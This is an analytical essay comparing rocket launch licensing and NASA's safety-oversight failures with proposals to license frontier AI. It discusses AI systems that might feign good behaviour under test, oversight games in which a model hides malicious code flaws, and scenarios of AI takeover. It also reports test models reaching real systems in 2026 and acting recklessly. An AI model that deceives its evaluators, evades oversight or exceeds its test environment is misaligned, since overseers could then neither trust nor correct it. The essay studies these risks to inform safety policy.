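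### The administration's voluntary approach

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026, eight days before Amodei's first essay. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch.

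Participating developers would give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even the rejected draft allowed only half the time the FAA has to review a rocket, although this comparison overstates the FAA's advantage, because one launch licence can cover years of flights by a vehicle that changes slowly.

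Amodei welcomed the order as a small step towards a larger role for government. But it conflicts with his proposal on the main point, whether anyone outside the company can refuse permission. In practice, the government still intervened twice that summer. A company applying to launch a rocket, by contrast, knows in advance what numerical standard it has to meet.

The administration's next move was also voluntary. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). VandeHei and Allen found no new laws by 2 December.

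One of the signatories is now subject to both systems. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the same company has to meet the FAA's casualty limit before it launches a rocket but needs no federal permission to release a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to get a licence.

### The charge of regulatory capture

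David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the usual term for Stross's complaint that regulators come to serve the firms they regulate. VandeHei and Allen report a slightly different complaint from Sacks, that testing and auditing are fixed costs that a large developer with one family of models can absorb but that would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses are starting to use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of an approval system.

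The June thresholds address much of this concern. A firm that adapts a small model for its own accounts department would not come close to 10²⁵ operations or $500 million in AI revenue. But the exemption also covers small models that may be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise, because users can remove most of their guardrails. A higher threshold makes it harder to argue that the rules protect incumbents, but it also reduces the protection they give the public.

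Under Amodei's plan, a start-up that grows would still face the full cost when it became a serious competitor. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compares the same problem in a rival plan published by OpenAI to a tollbooth. Spaceflight offers some reassurance that licensing need not keep out new competitors. SpaceX and Rocket Lab were both newcomers when they first obtained launch licences, and SpaceX went on to dominate the industry, though its present size raises the separate question of how much influence it has over the FAA.

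Other critics want regulation but object to AI companies designing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it is foolish to say that no regulation is needed and equally wrong to let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. A company's interest in a rule is a reason for someone else to set the thresholds and choose the tests, though it does not make the rule bad. Doing this work requires a government with enough expertise.

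Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the plan from the opposite side. He supports much of it, but thinks Amodei has to assume that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. FAA licensing rests on the same assumption about rockets, which holds because a company can always find a lighter payload, an emptier route or a more reliable engine. If there were currently no safe way to build a superintelligence, a properly working licensing office would have to refuse every application, despite pressure from companies that had already spent billions of dollars.

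### The missing calculation

A licensing office also needs agreed tests. Khan finds that there are none for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that even tests for cyber and biological capabilities are unsettled. OpenAI's plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate models before release and to develop the missing methods later with the companies whose models it evaluates. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Under the FAA's rule, by contrast, a rocket cannot launch without a licence, however late the agency is.

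Khan does not examine Amodei's framework in this analysis, but notes that it is very different from OpenAI's because it includes the power to block a release. That power makes the gap in measurement more serious. Rough tests may be enough for a government that can only publish its findings, but a government that can stop a product worth billions of dollars will have to defend its decision in court, where evaluators' worries would be a much weaker defence than a figure of 2 in 10,000.

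Some of the four risks are harder to measure than others. For cyberattacks, testers can give a model real software and count the flaws it finds. For biology, they can compare how far people get with and without a model's help. Both kinds of test leave out a lot, but testers know how the harm could happen and can use human attackers as a baseline. For loss of control, there is no record of comparable disasters from which to estimate a failure rate, and no accepted model of how a failure would unfold. Trained models also lack the kind of specification that lets engineers check a rocket part by part.

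Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues try to fill this gap in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), using a method borrowed from NASA and the nuclear industry. Assessors work through a model's capabilities and the ways each could lead to harm, then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands and write down their assumptions. This is better than testing for whichever dangers happen to come to mind. But the assessors have to rely on judgement for most of the estimates, whereas NASA's analysts use it to fill in where measurements are missing.

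*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues, comes closer to a calculation. It treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system, and rates both with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games, including a debate and a game in which one side hides a malicious flaw in code. From the results, they estimated that an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control before they build a superintelligence, as the physicist Arthur Compton did for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

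Those percentages estimate how often oversight would fail if a system were trying to defeat it, but not how likely a system is to try. In the rocket example, this would be like knowing that a failure would cause 0.01 casualties on average without knowing that the chance of failure is 2%. It is also unclear whether success in short games predicts anything about a real system with months to act. The work shows that researchers can study parts of the problem quantitatively, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether to grant a licence.

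The FAA's limit on expected casualties would be unusable for superintelligence even if engineers could measure the risk better. Suppose that losing control of a superintelligence could kill everyone, about eight billion people. To keep expected casualties below 1 in 10,000, the probability of that outcome would have to be below about 1 in 80 trillion. No test or safety argument could support such a figure for any complex machine. Regulators would have to choose a different limit. That choice would be political, because any limit they could check would permit a vastly greater risk to the whole population than the FAA permits to people living near a launch site.

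The requirement in Part 450 that may carry over best to AI is the ability to end a flight. It applies when a failure would have serious consequences, mostly regardless of how likely the failure is estimated to be. Under a similar rule for AI, developers wouldn't get permission to train or use a sufficiently capable model until they had shown that they could contain it and shut it down. The FAA can rely on this safeguard because the equipment that destroys a rocket is separate from the rocket's own controls and the rocket won't interfere with it. Amodei's company lists ways of containing and shutting down uncontrolled AI systems among promising research directions, in the area where it considers its own proposals least developed.

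## Testing, failure and the chance to try again

Requiring a company to be able to end a flight does little good if the equipment works too slowly. On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched the complete Starship rocket for the first time. The rocket pulverised its launch pad, climbed about 25 miles and exploded roughly four minutes after liftoff, according to Insurance Journal's *SpaceX’s Starship Probe Ends With 63 Regulatory Fixes* (2023). Fires from leaking propellant had cut the link to the main flight computer, and the rocket had gone into a spin. The destruct system then took nearly a minute to blow it up, which Fortune (2023) reports was much longer than expected.

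The explosion hurt nobody, and SpaceX called the flight a success because the rocket had cleared the pad. The company builds prototypes quickly, flies them before it knows whether they will work, and corrects whatever fails. The builders of a planetary probe can't do this, because nobody can reach the probe after it leaves. Much of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether it is more like a prototype rocket or a planetary probe.

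### Starship's fifteen flights

The FAA grounded Starship while SpaceX investigated the April flight under the agency's supervision. In September 2023 the FAA (2023) closed the investigation with 63 corrective actions. SpaceX had to redesign the launch pad and the hardware that had leaked, add reviews to its design process, and do more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, including the system that had been slow to destroy the rocket. The second flight, that November, went better. All 33 booster engines fired throughout the ascent and the two stages separated, but SpaceX then lost both. Fortune (2024) reported 17 more corrective actions after that flight.

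By June 2024 both stages could make controlled landings in the sea, and in October the launch tower's arms caught a returning booster. Then SpaceX introduced a redesigned upper stage and lost it on three flights in a row between January and May 2025. Much of what the company had learned from the old version evidently did not carry over to the new one.

By mid-November 2026 Starship had flown 15 times, with ten successful launches. A launch can count as a success even if the booster is destroyed on the way back, as happened in May 2026. The FAA again required an investigation (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026), which it closed on 13 July. Later that month the next booster exploded as it hit the water (Cameron and Kovac, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, 2026). In September Starship reached orbit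 for the first time and released 26 working satellites. In November the tower caught the upper stage for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026), although SpaceX had diverted that flight's booster into the sea.

SpaceX's older Falcon rockets show how reliable a design can become through repeated flights. By the end of November 2026, the Falcon 9 family had flown 721 times, with 718 complete successes, a record that no method of analysis on the ground has produced for a new rocket.

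But this way of working relies on failures that the company can recover from and other people will tolerate. In *We're Too Close to the Debris*, Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) investigated two Starship explosions over busy airspace in early 2025. Air traffic controllers had to close airspace at short notice, and pilots changed course to avoid falling debris. One plane with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption. It did not suspend or revoke Starship's licence after either explosion.

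### Two spacecraft that nobody could repair

NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. It was planned to work for 90 days but lasted more than six years. Nobody could visit the lander to make repairs, so its designers had built it to accept new software by radio. By November 1982 its battery was wearing out, and engineers on Earth sent an update to stop it from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. Once the antenna no longer pointed at Earth, the lander could not receive a correction. The engineers guessed where the antenna might be pointing and tried to reach the lander, but they never regained contact.

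Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992. Eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, it began pressurising its fuel tanks to prepare its main engine. It had switched off its transmitter for the procedure, as planned, and NASA never regained contact. Investigators had no data from the last minutes, so they could only infer the cause. Their best explanation was that oxidiser had leaked past valves during the cruise, collected in the plumbing, and reacted with fuel when the pressure rose, bursting a pipe. They also found that NASA had relied too heavily on a design for Earth-orbiting satellites, whose engines do not have to sit unused for eleven months before firing.

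The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, draws lessons from the losses of Viking 1 and Mars Observer. Viking 1 had a good way of correcting mistakes, but the lander was on Mars, so a mistake that damaged the means of correction could not be fixed. For Mars Observer, NASA had experience from earlier probes, test chambers, many years to prepare and an almost exact knowledge of the relevant physics. This preparation was nearly enough, but it was still the first Mars Observer mission, and no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

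Viking 1 is a less gloomy example than Yudkowsky suggests. The lander had already outlived its planned mission many times over, so its record shows that remote correction can be useful for years as well as fail. NASA also got another chance after Mars Observer, and in 1996 it launched Mars Global Surveyor with copies of most of the lost instruments. A failure is irretrievable when nobody can repair the system or try again. These failures were irretrievable only for the individual spacecraft and the people who had staked their careers on them.

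In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Steven Adler compares a failed Mars landing with the failure Yudkowsky fears from superintelligence. A space agency can attempt another landing after a few years' work and some hundreds of millions of dollars, but human extinction would leave no one to try again.

### Why a safe test may mislead

Yudkowsky's main argument is that any test people can survive must differ from the situation that matters. While AI systems are too weak to defeat humanity, researchers can experiment on them, fail and try again. Once a system could defeat humanity if it tried, they have to rely on the methods they developed earlier. They can't check beforehand whether those methods work on a system that powerful, because a failed check would kill everyone.

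Unlike a space probe in a vacuum chamber, a capable AI system might behave well during testing in order to be deployed. Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Even a thief would return the ten dollars to keep the chance of stealing more. Likewise, an AI system that can tell it is too weak to win has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. Good behaviour during testing is therefore weak evidence of what the system would do with more power, particularly if it can recognise a test.

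Some people answer that AI will improve gradually, so there will be time to learn. Yudkowsky replies by citing the fall of France in 1940, when German troops crossed the border gradually, one battalion after another, but France did not have time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences. He similarly objects to the suggestion that several superintelligences could keep one another in check, because that scheme would itself have to work the first time. Adler applies the same reasoning to plans for detecting misalignment early and switching the system off, but admits to being torn, since it ought to be possible to add some safety this way.

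This argument establishes less than Yudkowsky's overall view that people using present methods are almost certain to fail. He thinks alignment is too difficult to get right on the first attempt that matters, though *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) does not call it impossible for human scientists with a century and unlimited retries. Having only one attempt is just part of his reason. He also thinks researchers understand what happens inside AI systems far less well than NASA understood Mars Observer.

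### What a retry is worth

Having more attempts can greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of failure and one success is enough. With five independent attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the chance of success is about 97%. To do equally well, someone with a single attempt would need to reduce the failure rate sixteenfold, from 50% to about 3%.

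SpaceX does better than this because it corrects faults between flights. If its corrections reduced the chance of failure from 50% to 40%, 30%, 20% and then 10%, the chance that all five flights would fail would be about 0.12%. To match that, a single attempt would need a failure rate more than 400 times lower than 50%. But retries do little about a flaw that affects every attempt. If there is a 10% chance that the basic design cannot work at all, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 90%.

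All this assumes that failures are survivable. If every attempt has to succeed, more attempts raise the risk of disaster. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expects several such attempts, because each generation of AI may help to build the next, and notes that two attempts with a one-third chance of failure each would make disaster more likely than not. Even with a 3% chance of failure each time, five attempts would carry about a one-in-seven chance of disaster.

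The sixteenfold figure is a ratio of failure rates. It does not measure how much extra work a developer would have to do to get from one rate to the other, which is the first issue Yudkowsky's critics raise.

### How much earlier systems can teach

After a SpaceX rocket exploded in April 2023, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that an executive whose first prototype did not reach orbit and land safely was not qualified to run a company building general AI, and that no other human was either. He meant that a species able to make a superintelligence work the first time would find a rocket easy by comparison, but many readers took the post as a criticism of SpaceX.

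Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that the argument confuses having no chance to experiment with having no chance to retry. A company that must not fail on its first full launch can still test engines, fly smaller rockets and run simulations. Christiano supposed for the sake of argument that deploying powerful AI safely is as hard as flying the largest rocket ever built without a failure. The important question would then be how much succeeding the first time adds to the budget. An extra 10% would be manageable. Doubling the budget would be a serious problem but nowhere near a reason to expect doom, while a tenfold increase would require solving a hard political problem, since companies would be under pressure to skip the extra work.

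Starship's explosion is weak evidence about which figure is right, because SpaceX was not trying very hard to prevent it. Another participant in the discussion argued that cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take at least ten times the money and time, and probably far more. Even if the money and time needed rose only in proportion to the reduction in risk, the sixteenfold reduction in the example above would take sixteen times as much, well into the range that worried Christiano. Christiano found the proportional estimate more reasonable, but not very relevant to Starship. He put the chance that Starship's first flight would fail at far above 90%, and reducing a risk that high is easier than perfecting a rocket that already works nine times out of ten.

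If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's argument also needs the premise that learning from safe experiments is much harder in alignment than in rocketry. Yudkowsky believes this, for the reasons he gives about systems that can recognise a test, but a rocket explosion is not evidence for it.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) accepts that there may well be a first critical try, which he defines as the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. But he points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, usually by practising where less is at stake. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and returned. Carlsmith also expects researchers to learn from non-fatal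 AI failures, perhaps by catching systems that try to take over and fail.

Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid some of these critical tries. A single AI system can take over only if it is stronger than everyone who would oppose it, and he thinks people should work to prevent any system from becoming that strong. It would be harder to keep many AI systems from being able to take over together, because people would probably be relying on some of them to restrain the others. Keeping the systems from coordinating might help for a while, but in the worst case many of them could seize power separately within a short time, for instance during a war.

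Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, expects several rounds of danger as AI systems become more capable, but thinks that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce the risk in each. Researchers could use the weaker systems to test methods of control, strengthen defences and help with alignment research. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Marks says that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much this preparation would help, and that the essay does not settle the matter. Yudkowsky's defenders insist he never said that experiments teach nothing, only that they will not teach enough. The two sides therefore agree more than their tone suggests. They differ over how much experiments can teach, and historical examples can't resolve that because they include both failures, such as Mars Observer, and successes, such as Apollo 11.

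Researchers could obtain some of the missing evidence by developing a safety method on today's models, writing down how often they expect it to fail on the next generation, and then checking. A long run of accurate forecasts, including forecasts for models with new designs, would support Christiano, Carlsmith and Marks. Errors that grew as the gap in capability widened would support Yudkowsky. Starship's losses in 2025 suggest that forecasting should be hardest just after a redesign, and AI developers change a great deal from one model to the next.

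Researchers would also need to measure how differently models behave when they believe nobody is testing them. Results from safe tests would deserve more trust if this difference shrank as models improved, or if researchers could reliably detect it from a model's internal workings. This evidence couldn't cover the final step to a system that could take over. But a developer that can't predict how its next model will fail has little reason to trust its predictions about a superintelligence.

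### Engineering for a single attempt

Some engineers already specialise in making things work the first time. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, launched in 2018, carries instruments into the Sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested them in advance. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes describes how his former colleagues built a working sensor package for the probe. Byrnes was a physicist at their engineering firm from 2015 to 2021 and now researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

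These engineers begin with an exact specification. A sensor might have to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise. They also establish the temperature, vibration, radiation and other conditions it has to work in. They then build models that predict how the whole device will perform from the tolerances of its parts. The models include the chance that parts will fail, so they usually show a need for backups and safety margins.

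The tests that follow are meant to check the models as well as the device. When engineers shake a sensor or put it in a vacuum chamber, they take many measurements and compare them with the models' predictions. An unexpected reading can worry them even if the sensor survives, because it suggests that they don't fully understand the device. Passing the test shows only that the sensor works in the chamber, and checking the models allows engineers to rely on it in a place they can't test. They also inspect the work at every stage of assembly, and they need an organisation that studies its near misses, which NASA did not always do in the years before it lost the shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

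Byrnes does not think anyone can yet apply this method to AGI, because nobody could write the specification. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Such an AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do in situations its makers had not imagined. Its environment would be equally hard to specify, because AGIs would be changing the world as they worked.

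He still regards the method as the minimum for a system that must work the first time. The specification would probably have to describe an AGI's motives rather than its actions, and researchers would need to understand those motives well enough to predict what the AGI would do in situations they couldn't test. He doesn't know how to do this and thinks the field is nowhere close.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI took a much more hopeful view in Twitter posts that Byrnes quotes. In 2021 he wrote that adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough, and that people worried about extinction had made a terrible mistake by rejecting those practices. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of specifications for how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

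Developers have since written long specifications for their models, and a commenter on Byrnes's essay says that this is a large part of safety work on products such as ChatGPT. Byrnes objects that longer lists of rules would not solve his problem, because an AGI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes in a list of any length. If it reliably follows their spirit, "don't do bad things" would do as well as 300 pages. This seems too dismissive, because people who mean well still disagree about what counts as bad, and testers can use a detailed specification to decide what to look for. But Byrnes is right that writing down the desired behaviour doesn't provide a model for predicting whether the system will behave that way.

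Another commenter suggests specifying only the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, as safety engineers do to prevent industrial accidents. The FAA's casualty limit for launches is a rule of this kind. For AI, this approach would at least make the task smaller. Byrnes replies to a similar proposal that nobody knows how to get the required understanding even for an instruction such as "don't break the law".

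A third suggestion is to make narrow parts of an AI system extremely reliable. Byrnes compares this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but might fail nearly every time at high speed in cold rain. He makes the same point about gradual progress with an example from nuclear weapons. If people feared that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, they would learn little by exploding one a tenth as large and, if the atmosphere didn't ignite, doubling the size. But the small explosion could be very informative if physicists had a theory that predicted its temperature and how quickly the heat would escape. Marks and Carlsmith also need something like that theory for results from weaker AI to be good evidence about stronger AI.

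### How well AI companies isolate their tests

Everyone in this dispute wants researchers to experiment on systems that can't yet do serious harm, and such experiments are safe only if the system can't affect the outside world. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests. In the cases Anthropic described in September, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. In October, after finding that models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

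The people running these tests had left a way out by mistake. The cases therefore suggest that experienced developers can overlook such an error, but they are poor evidence that an AI system could escape from a well-built test environment. The FAA can mark a rocket's danger area on a map and keep ships and aircraft out of it, while the boundary of an AI test may depend on one network setting. The damage was limited and the companies could correct their procedures, so these were the kind of failure Carlsmith hopes people will learn from.

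Yudkowsky fears a system that behaves well because it thinks somebody is testing it, but Anthropic's models seem to have behaved badly partly because they thought they were only in a test. In both cases, testers would have to know what a model believes about its situation to interpret its behaviour.

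## Independent safety oversight and how it weakens

Organisations that test dangerous machines need somebody willing to act on a bad result. The managers who could act are usually the people a delay would hurt most, so these organisations often give a separate safety authority the job of objecting. NASA has tried several versions of this arrangement, which failed before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and did too little before the troubled flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. Investigators documented each case in detail, so NASA's record shows unusually well how oversight weakens inside a capable organisation.

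### What an overseer needs

The people in a safety authority need budgets and careers that do not depend on the project they check. If a project manager pays the safety engineers and writes their appraisals, they will be reluctant to delay a launch. They also need prompt access to data, including records of faults that have not yet done harm, and enough expertise to understand it. They need the power to stop a flight, because managers can ignore advice. After an accident, the investigators should come from outside, since the people who approved a design have reasons to settle for a narrow explanation.

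The US Navy has maintained such an arrangement for decades. Its SUBSAFE programme, created in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank, keeps authority over technical requirements separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer for the OECD's AI policy site, recommends SUBSAFE as an example to AI developers because the Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it. Nobody has established why the uncertified Scorpion sank in 1968, so the essay goes too far in blaming its lack of certification.

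### Challenger and the O-rings

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. A test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, though the design required them to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in memos in 1978 and 1979. Investigators never found a reply, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. The designers had expected no damage, but NASA and Thiokol responded by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.

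Inspectors found a problem with these joints on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of later flights. In 1985 gas eroded an O-ring in a similar joint to a depth of 0.171 inches, though a review had predicted at most 0.070. Marshall then imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Its booster manager waived the constraint six times in a row, and the senior officials responsible for launches did not know it existed.

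Safety staff should have caught this, but the Rogers Commission found that NASA had let its safety programme weaken. At headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring project offices to report most safety problems to the managers above them. The safety director at another NASA centre had proposed the change.

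In a teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986, with a cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. A Marshall official said he was appalled by the recommendation. During a break, a senior Thiokol executive asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. NASA launched the next morning at 36°F, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

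The engineers' evidence was weak. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but found itself that evening trying to prove that they would fail. Neither side had enough data to prove its case, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof.

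### Feynman's arithmetic and Vaughan's explanation

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle programme lost two of 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

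Managers took comfort from the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the true risk was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the safe flights were very weak evidence for the lower figure. The damaged O-rings were much better evidence, but managers found them reassuring too. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth that made one fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has already failed.

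The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident was a mistake. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she first chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct, believing, as many people did, that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial apparent violations in detail and found that NASA's rules had permitted all of them. She called what had gone wrong the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. NASA's engineers kept applying fixes and the shuttle kept returning, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, so the fault came to look like an acceptable risk.

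Vaughan's account is more worrying for anyone designing oversight than the story about misconduct. An auditor can catch people who break rules, but one checking NASA's waivers might well have found the paperwork in order. To see the problem, someone had to compare each flight with the original design instead of with the previous flight. But her account doesn't explain everything, because some engineers never accepted the fault. Engineers at Marshall objected before the shuttle had flown, and engineers at Thiokol objected the night before the accident. They could have taken their objections to an independent authority after their managers rejected them, had there been one.

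### Columbia and the independent technical authority

NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters in July 1986, but the head of the office had no direct authority over safety staff at the field centres, who still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA left it in place. In 1996 NASA began to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor and gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Three years later a review team warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risks.

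Another familiar fault by then was that insulating foam often came off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and struck the vehicle. In October 2002 a piece hit a booster. Managers had classed earlier losses from the same part of the tank as anomalies, but this time they only assigned someone to study the problem, with a deadline after the next launch. On 16 January 2003 foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after liftoff. Engineers wanted better pictures of the damage but did not get them. During the flight, the chair of the mission management team called the earlier reasons for accepting foam loss "lousy", but she was mostly worried about delaying the next mission. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven people.

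The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes safety staff who stayed silent in important meetings and often accepted serious risks without supporting analysis, although NASA officials had told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. It had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

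The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would take waiver decisions away from managers, whereas an ordinary safety office only comments on them. Under such a system, Marshall's booster manager could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself. The drawback is that people who aren't responsible for the schedule may ask for too many delays, though the board evidently saw little danger of this at NASA.

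NASA gave its technical experts more independence after 2003, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without another loss before it retired in 2011. That is too few flights to show that the change worked.

### Starliner and the second supplier

In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It hired two companies so that flights could continue if one had to stop. Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's $2.6 billion, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Under these contracts, the companies designed their own vehicles, and NASA supervised them much less closely than it had supervised earlier contractors.

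Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on both its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Even before the first flight, tests had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem, and in June 2024 it launched the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on Starliner. As they approached the space station, five thrusters failed and Starliner could no longer move forward to dock. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

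NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes interviews in which staff described yelling in meetings and said that presenting an opposing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had complained of the same reversal 38 years earlier. Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* reports that staff outside Boeing and NASA's crew programme felt particularly excluded.

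This time, though, the doubters prevailed. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. On Starliner's way down another thruster failed, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. If that one had also failed with a crew aboard, they would have died. NASA's oversight was therefore better at the last decision than it had been in 1986, but it was poor at most of the earlier ones.

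The programme that had approved Starliner's flight at first investigated it together with Boeing. NASA chartered an independent team only in February 2025, eight months after the launch. The team finished in November 2025, and NASA published the team's report in February 2026. NASA declared the flight a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. That category includes the two shuttle losses, but also any accident costing more than $2 million and some unexpected losses of control. Starliner's problems cost the government about $200 million.

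The Type A label matters because it requires an independent investigation and puts the mishap in the databases that engineers use to learn from past failures. After the first uncrewed flight, NASA had announced that it would classify the problems as a "high visibility close call" and review Boeing's workplace culture. It used no such label while two astronauts were in orbit with a damaged spacecraft. NASA's outside safety panel thought that a prompt classification would have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how to bring them home. An organisation that classifies its own failures can delay the outside scrutiny that a classification would trigger.

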